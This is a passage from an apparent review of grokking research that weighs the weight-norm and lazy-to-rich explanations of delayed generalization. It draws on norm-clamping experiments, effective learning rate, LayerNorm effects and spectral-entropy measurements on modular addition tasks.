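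The repeated rescaling might itself disturb training. *What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* tests this by training a network past memorization, saving it, and continuing from the saved state in several ways. One copy is clamped at its current norm and another at a norm 15% higher. Both are rescaled at every step, yet the second took 3.36 times as long to grok with modulus 59 and 3.27 times as long with modulus 97. These factors are close to the roughly 3.1 that the exponential relation predicts for a 15% rise from the usual grokking norm.

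However, the clamp study comes from the group behind *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* and, like that preprint, needs independent replication. *Structure-Specific Representational Priors Causally Control the Grokking Delay* (2026) reports a related result for networks trained with an added objective that inflates their norm. Clamping the norm at 45 made all ten networks grok, with a median speed-up of 8.6 times. But the paper calls a study that swept clamp values its companion, so it is probably not an independent replication. Its results also give a reason to doubt that the norm alone sets the delay, because two other methods kept the norm at nearly equal values, 56 and 57, but produced speed-ups of 6.6 and 2.8 times.

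### Why a single change of norm has little effect

Truong and colleagues also rescaled the weights once, after memorization, then let training continue freely. Setting the norm to between 0.7 and 1.3 times its usual grokking value left the time to grok within about 15% of an ordinary run. Permanently clamping the norm at different values across the narrower range of 0.9 to 1.15 changed the time to grok 7.3-fold. They cite a similar result from Rupa (2026), who multiplied the size of the last hidden features in image classifiers by 0.3 or 3. The features returned to their usual size, and the later stages of training took about as long as before.

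The small effect of a single rescaling is consistent with the weight-norm account, because the free-training delay formula also predicts a modest effect. With η = 0.001 and λ = 1, decay alone reduces the norm from the top of that range to the bottom in ln(1.3/0.7)/0.001, or about 620 steps. An ordinary run took roughly 4,000 steps, judging by the networks clamped at their usual norm.

The results from a low starting norm are harder to reconcile with either account. When Truong and colleagues started the network with smaller weights and let the norm change during training, it moved back towards its usual value and grokking came no sooner. Under both accounts, the delay should have been shorter. Proponents of either account can reply that memorization pushed the norm back up, but they must then give up the claim that the starting norm, or starting laziness, is enough to predict the delay in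 this network.

### Whether weaker decay would do the same

A clamp at a low norm might just be another form of regularization. To check, Truong and colleagues trained unclamped networks with weight decay λ from 1 to 8. Stronger decay lowered the norm at grokking and shortened the delay, and networks clamped below their usual norm followed the same relation between norm and delay. They therefore don't claim that low clamps have an effect of their own.

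They go too far in arguing, for the high clamps, that no setting of weight decay would take a network to the norms of 63 to 71 at which it groks so slowly. Their comparison left out values of λ below 1, and in their own free runs with λ = 0.3, networks grokked at a norm of about 63. A fair test would compare how long those runs took to grok with the 13,426 steps that networks clamped at 62.8 needed.

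Truong and colleagues did try weaker weight decay on sparse parity, where the label depends on only a few of the inputs. It reproduced the delays caused by clamping the norm at high values. The norm at grokking also changed with the amount of training data. They suggest that sparse parity has good solutions over a wide range of norms, while the solution to modular addition is tied more closely to one scale, but they haven't tested this explanation.

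### How the clamp bears on the two accounts

A network that groks with its norm held at 71 doesn't need its norm to fall to 55 first. This rules out the simplest version of the weight-norm account, in which generalization begins when the norm crosses a fixed threshold. It also suggests a different reading of Liu and colleagues' U-shaped curve, which plots test loss at each fixed norm once training appears to have settled. A network clamped at 71 would have had a high test loss at step 20,000 and a low one by step 47,000, so part of the curve's right-hand side could come from networks that needed more training.

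*The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking* states a theorem that delayed generalization is possible only if the memorizing solution has a larger norm than the generalizing one. When the norm is held fixed, the two solutions have the same norm and generalization is still late, so grokking doesn't always require this difference. This doesn't contradict the theorem, which assumes ordinary training with weight decay.

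The weight-norm account's remaining claim is that a larger norm slows generalization, which the lazy-to-rich account also predicts. This network multiplies together weights from its embeddings, hidden layer and output layer, so it is roughly homogeneous of degree 3. Raising the held norm from 46.4 to 71.0, a factor of 1.53, therefore multiplies the laziness measure a c^L/s by about 1.53³, or 3.6. Neither account predicted that the delay would grow exponentially.

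*What Does the Weight Norm Control in Grokking?* proposes that, under cross-entropy, the norm acts through the scale of the logits. As a rough illustration, if the logits scale with the cube of the norm, a 15% larger norm multiplies them by about 1.5. If an example's correct logit exceeds that of a single rival by 5, its loss is about 0.007. Multiplying that gap by 1.5 reduces the loss to about 0.0005. The gradient that drives further changes in the weights is then much smaller, although AdamW offsets some of the reduction by rescaling it.

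This explanation is compatible with both accounts. A large output scale also makes a network lazy, as the lazy-to-rich account requires. A defender of the weight-norm account can say that the critical norm is the one that gives the logits a suitable size.

Deciding between the accounts requires knowing how the features changed while the norm was constant. Truong and colleagues did not measure the NTK, so their results don't show whether networks at high norms kept their initial features for longer. They also clamped only the total norm, so each layer's share of it could still change, and these shares drifted by up to about six percentage points, as in free training. They did not clamp each layer separately, which would have let them change the balance between layers, and with it the laziness of the network, without changing the total norm.

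### The effective learning rate

Lyle and colleagues offer another reason why the norm could matter. A training step of a given size changes large weights proportionally less than small ones. They describe this with an *effective learning rate*, which for optimizers such as Adam is

η / ‖w‖

because the size of Adam's steps hardly depends on the size of the gradient. For gradient descent, if rescaling the weights leaves the network's output unchanged, the effective learning rate is η/‖w‖². Doubling the weights then halves the gradient, and the smaller step is also divided by a norm twice as large.

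A simplified calculation in their appendix connects this quantity to feature learning. They treat each update to a hidden layer as random, with typical size σ before multiplication by η. If the layer's weights have scale c, one step turns the representation of an input through an angle whose cosine is about

1 / √(1 + (ησ/c)²)

With ησ = 0.1 and c = 1, the angle is 5.7 degrees. Doubling the weights reduces it to 2.9 degrees, and doubling η as well returns it to 5.7 degrees.

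The effective learning rate is how fast the weights change relative to their size, and a network is lazier the less its weights must change, relative to their size, before it fits its data. In an ordinary network, a larger norm both lowers the effective learning rate and reduces the relative change required. An experiment that changes only the norm therefore can't show which of the two affects the delay.

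Lyle and colleagues trained a transformer with one attention block on 20% of the table for addition modulo 117. Nearly all their networks fitted the training data within about 1,000 steps, and training continued for a million. They varied the learning rate and weight decay in two sets of runs, one in which the norm changed freely and one in which they periodically rescaled the weights to their original norm. The rescaled networks generalized quickly and consistently, whereas the free ones needed strong weight decay to generalize that way. In the free networks, changing the learning rate had a larger effect than changing the weight decay. Lyle and colleagues conclude that the effective learning rate, not the norm on its own, is responsible for grokking.

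The rescaled runs show that the norm doesn't have to fall below its initial value. But rescaling also prevents the norm from growing during memorization, so these networks probably had smaller weights and a higher effective learning rate than the networks trained without rescaling. Liu and colleagues' account could therefore also explain why the rescaled networks generalized quickly.

In the clamp study, Truong and colleagues varied the norm and the learning rate separately. They point out that changing the held norm altered the time to grok about 19-fold, while changing the learning rate over a much wider range altered it about twofold. Two entries from opposite corners of their table give a more direct comparison. Networks with norm 71.0 and η = 0.008 took 11 times as long to grok as those with norm 46.4 and η = 0.001, even though their effective learning rate was 5.2 times as high. If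 the effective learning rate set the delay, they should have grokked sooner.

In this network, the norm has a large effect that the effective learning rate can't explain. Raising the learning rate eightfold at a norm of 54.6 still shortened the time to grok from 4,077 steps to 1,256. This network has no normalization layers, though, and the effective learning rate is an exact substitute for the norm only when rescaling the weights leaves the output unchanged.

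### Normalization layers

If a weight matrix W feeds directly into a normalization layer such as LayerNorm, the layer divides out any factor c that multiplies W. The network is therefore homogeneous of degree L = 0 in W, so the factor c^L in the laziness measure is always 1.

The norm of W therefore no longer affects laziness, but it still affects the relative size of each step. With Adam, doubling W is equivalent to halving its learning rate. Weight decay on W also has a different role, because shrinking W leaves the output alone and gradually raises the effective learning rate. (In a transformer this is only approximate for a single matrix, because each block adds its output to a running total before the next normalization. The total keeps its direction only if all its parts grow together.)

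Normalization thus removes the link between weight norm and laziness. If the norm delays grokking mainly by making networks lazy, clamping the norm of weights that feed into normalization layers should affect grokking much less than clamping the norm in a network without normalization.

Truong and colleagues tested one-layer attention models with and without LayerNorm. With LayerNorm, runs with unconstrained weights grokked at total norms that varied considerably with the learning rate and the amount of training data. The norm of the unembedding, the final matrix that produces the logits, was much more consistent. The unembedding comes after the last normalization layer, so its size still affects the output. They then clamped the norm of one group of weights at a time. Holding the unembedding above its usual norm delayed grokking by at most a factor of about two, and clamping weights earlier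 in the network had a comparable effect.

Without LayerNorm, clamping the total norm had a much larger effect than it had in the first network:

| Held norm | Relative to free runs | Median step at grokking |
|---|---|---|
| 31.4 | 0.85 | 718 |
| 36.9 | 1.00 | 6,608 |
| 42.4 | 1.15 | 73,966 |
| 44.3 | 1.20 | 99,920 |

All 16 networks grokked in every setting. The exponent was about 15, twice the earlier value, so architecture strongly affects how much a given rise in norm delays grokking.

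Truong and colleagues conclude that the norm controls the delay only where it sets the scale of the function. This fits Kumar and colleagues' view that the norm matters because it affects laziness, since the effect is large where the two are linked. However, Truong and colleagues' comparison changes more than the presence of LayerNorm. They clamped separate groups of weights in one model and the total norm in the other, and they acknowledge that several norms together might still control the delay in the normalized model. The unembedding result also fits the lazy-to-rich account poorly. Apart from any output bias, enlarging the unembedding has the same effect on the output as raising the output multiplier, so it should make the network lazier and noticeably delay grokking. But it delayed grokking no more than clamping earlier weights did.

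Lyle and colleagues found that normalization can also make a fixed norm harmful. When they added LayerNorm to their transformer and kept rescaling the weights to their original norm, it no longer generalized. They explain that LayerNorm made the inputs to attention much larger, so each symbol's attention concentrated on very few others and became hard to adjust. A network can correct this by shrinking the matrices that compute attention, but not if its norm is fixed. The transformer generalized again when they applied weight decay to the trainable scale factors in the normalization layers. In these networks, the size of the inputs to attention mattered more than the total norm, and a high effective learning rate was not enough for generalization.

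They used this corrected design to test whether they could start grokking at a chosen time. They first trained at a learning rate too low for grokking, in some runs for several hundred thousand steps, and then raised it. Raising it to 0.01 changed which hidden units were active on which inputs, and the network generalized. Raising it only to 0.001 changed these patterns too little for the network to generalize.

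This is some of the clearest evidence that features can change, and a delay can end, without the norm of the weight matrices falling. However, the normalization layers' scale factors were also subject to decay. If the learning rate multiplies that decay, as in AdamW, raising the learning rate would also have made the scale factors shrink faster. The signals entering attention may therefore have become smaller as the features changed, even though the weight matrices kept their norm.

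### Networks with the same norm and different delays

The clamp experiments measure how the delay changes with the norm. One can also match the norms of two networks and change something else. If their delays differ, the norm can't be the only cause.

*Grokking Tickets* (Minegishi et al., 2023) made such a comparison using sparse subnetworks, which keep only some of a network's weights and set the rest to zero. According to Truong and colleagues, one of these subnetworks generalized faster than a dense network of the same norm. The choice of connections therefore affects the delay independently of the total norm. The comparison is weaker evidence about laziness, because matching the total norm doesn't match the size of the individual weights. If a subnetwork keeps a tenth of the weights, they must be about three times as large on average to give the same norm. The subnetwork's initial features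 may also suit the task better.

Truong, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation*, tried to slow the change in features without changing the norm. The preprint shares authors with the clamp study. They trained a one-layer transformer on 20% of the table for addition modulo 97 and measured how evenly its last hidden features spread over the available directions. Their measure, normalized spectral entropy, is the logarithm of the features' effective rank (which Singh and colleagues also used) divided by that logarithm's largest possible value. It is 1 when the features use all directions equally and 0 when they use only one. In their networks, which had 128 directions, it fell from about 0.78 at the start to about 0.61 at grokking, which corresponds to a drop in effective rank from roughly 44 to 19.

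To keep the entropy from falling, they replaced each example's features at every training step with a mix of 90% its own and 10% another example's. In another set of runs, they also rescaled the weights so that their norm matched that of the ordinary runs throughout training.

| Training | Networks that grokked | Mean step at grokking |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 10 of 10 | 14,360 |
| Mixed features | 10 of 10 | 19,420 |
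| Mixed features, matched norm | 28 of 30 | 22,664 |

With the norm matched, mixing delayed grokking by about 8,300 steps, or 58%, so a difference in norm can't explain the delay. The true effect may be larger, because the average leaves out two networks that did not grok within 50,000 steps. The preprint concludes that the fall in entropy, not the norm, is the main driver of grokking.

That conclusion goes further than the experiment allows. Mixing gives the network a blurred version of each example and may simply make the task harder to learn. The preprint itself mentions possible effects on the gradients, on AdamW's running estimates and on attention. Falling entropy is also not enough for generalization. In a network without attention, learning addition modulo 41, the entropy fell to 0.15 while test accuracy stayed near zero for 80,000 steps. (The network in the clamp study also had no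 attention, and it did grok with this modulus, so the failure depends on details of the set-up.)

The ordinary runs are separate evidence against a simple norm threshold. Their norm rose and then levelled off, and the networks generalized while it was high. Some saved states had nearly the same norm but very different test accuracy. In *The Norm-Separation Delay Law of Grokking*, by contrast, a similar transformer with the same learning rate and weight decay lost more than 90% of its squared norm between memorization and the end of training. That transformer trained on half the table instead of a fifth, which may explain the difference.

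Entropy began to fall at about step 200, soon after memorization, and kept falling until the networks generalized more than 10,000 steps later. Over the same period, the main directions of the features became increasingly aligned with the periodic patterns that solve modular addition. The features were therefore changing in a useful direction for almost the whole delay. This supports the lazy-to-rich account's claim that features are learned slowly, but not its claim that the initial features stay nearly fixed for a long period.
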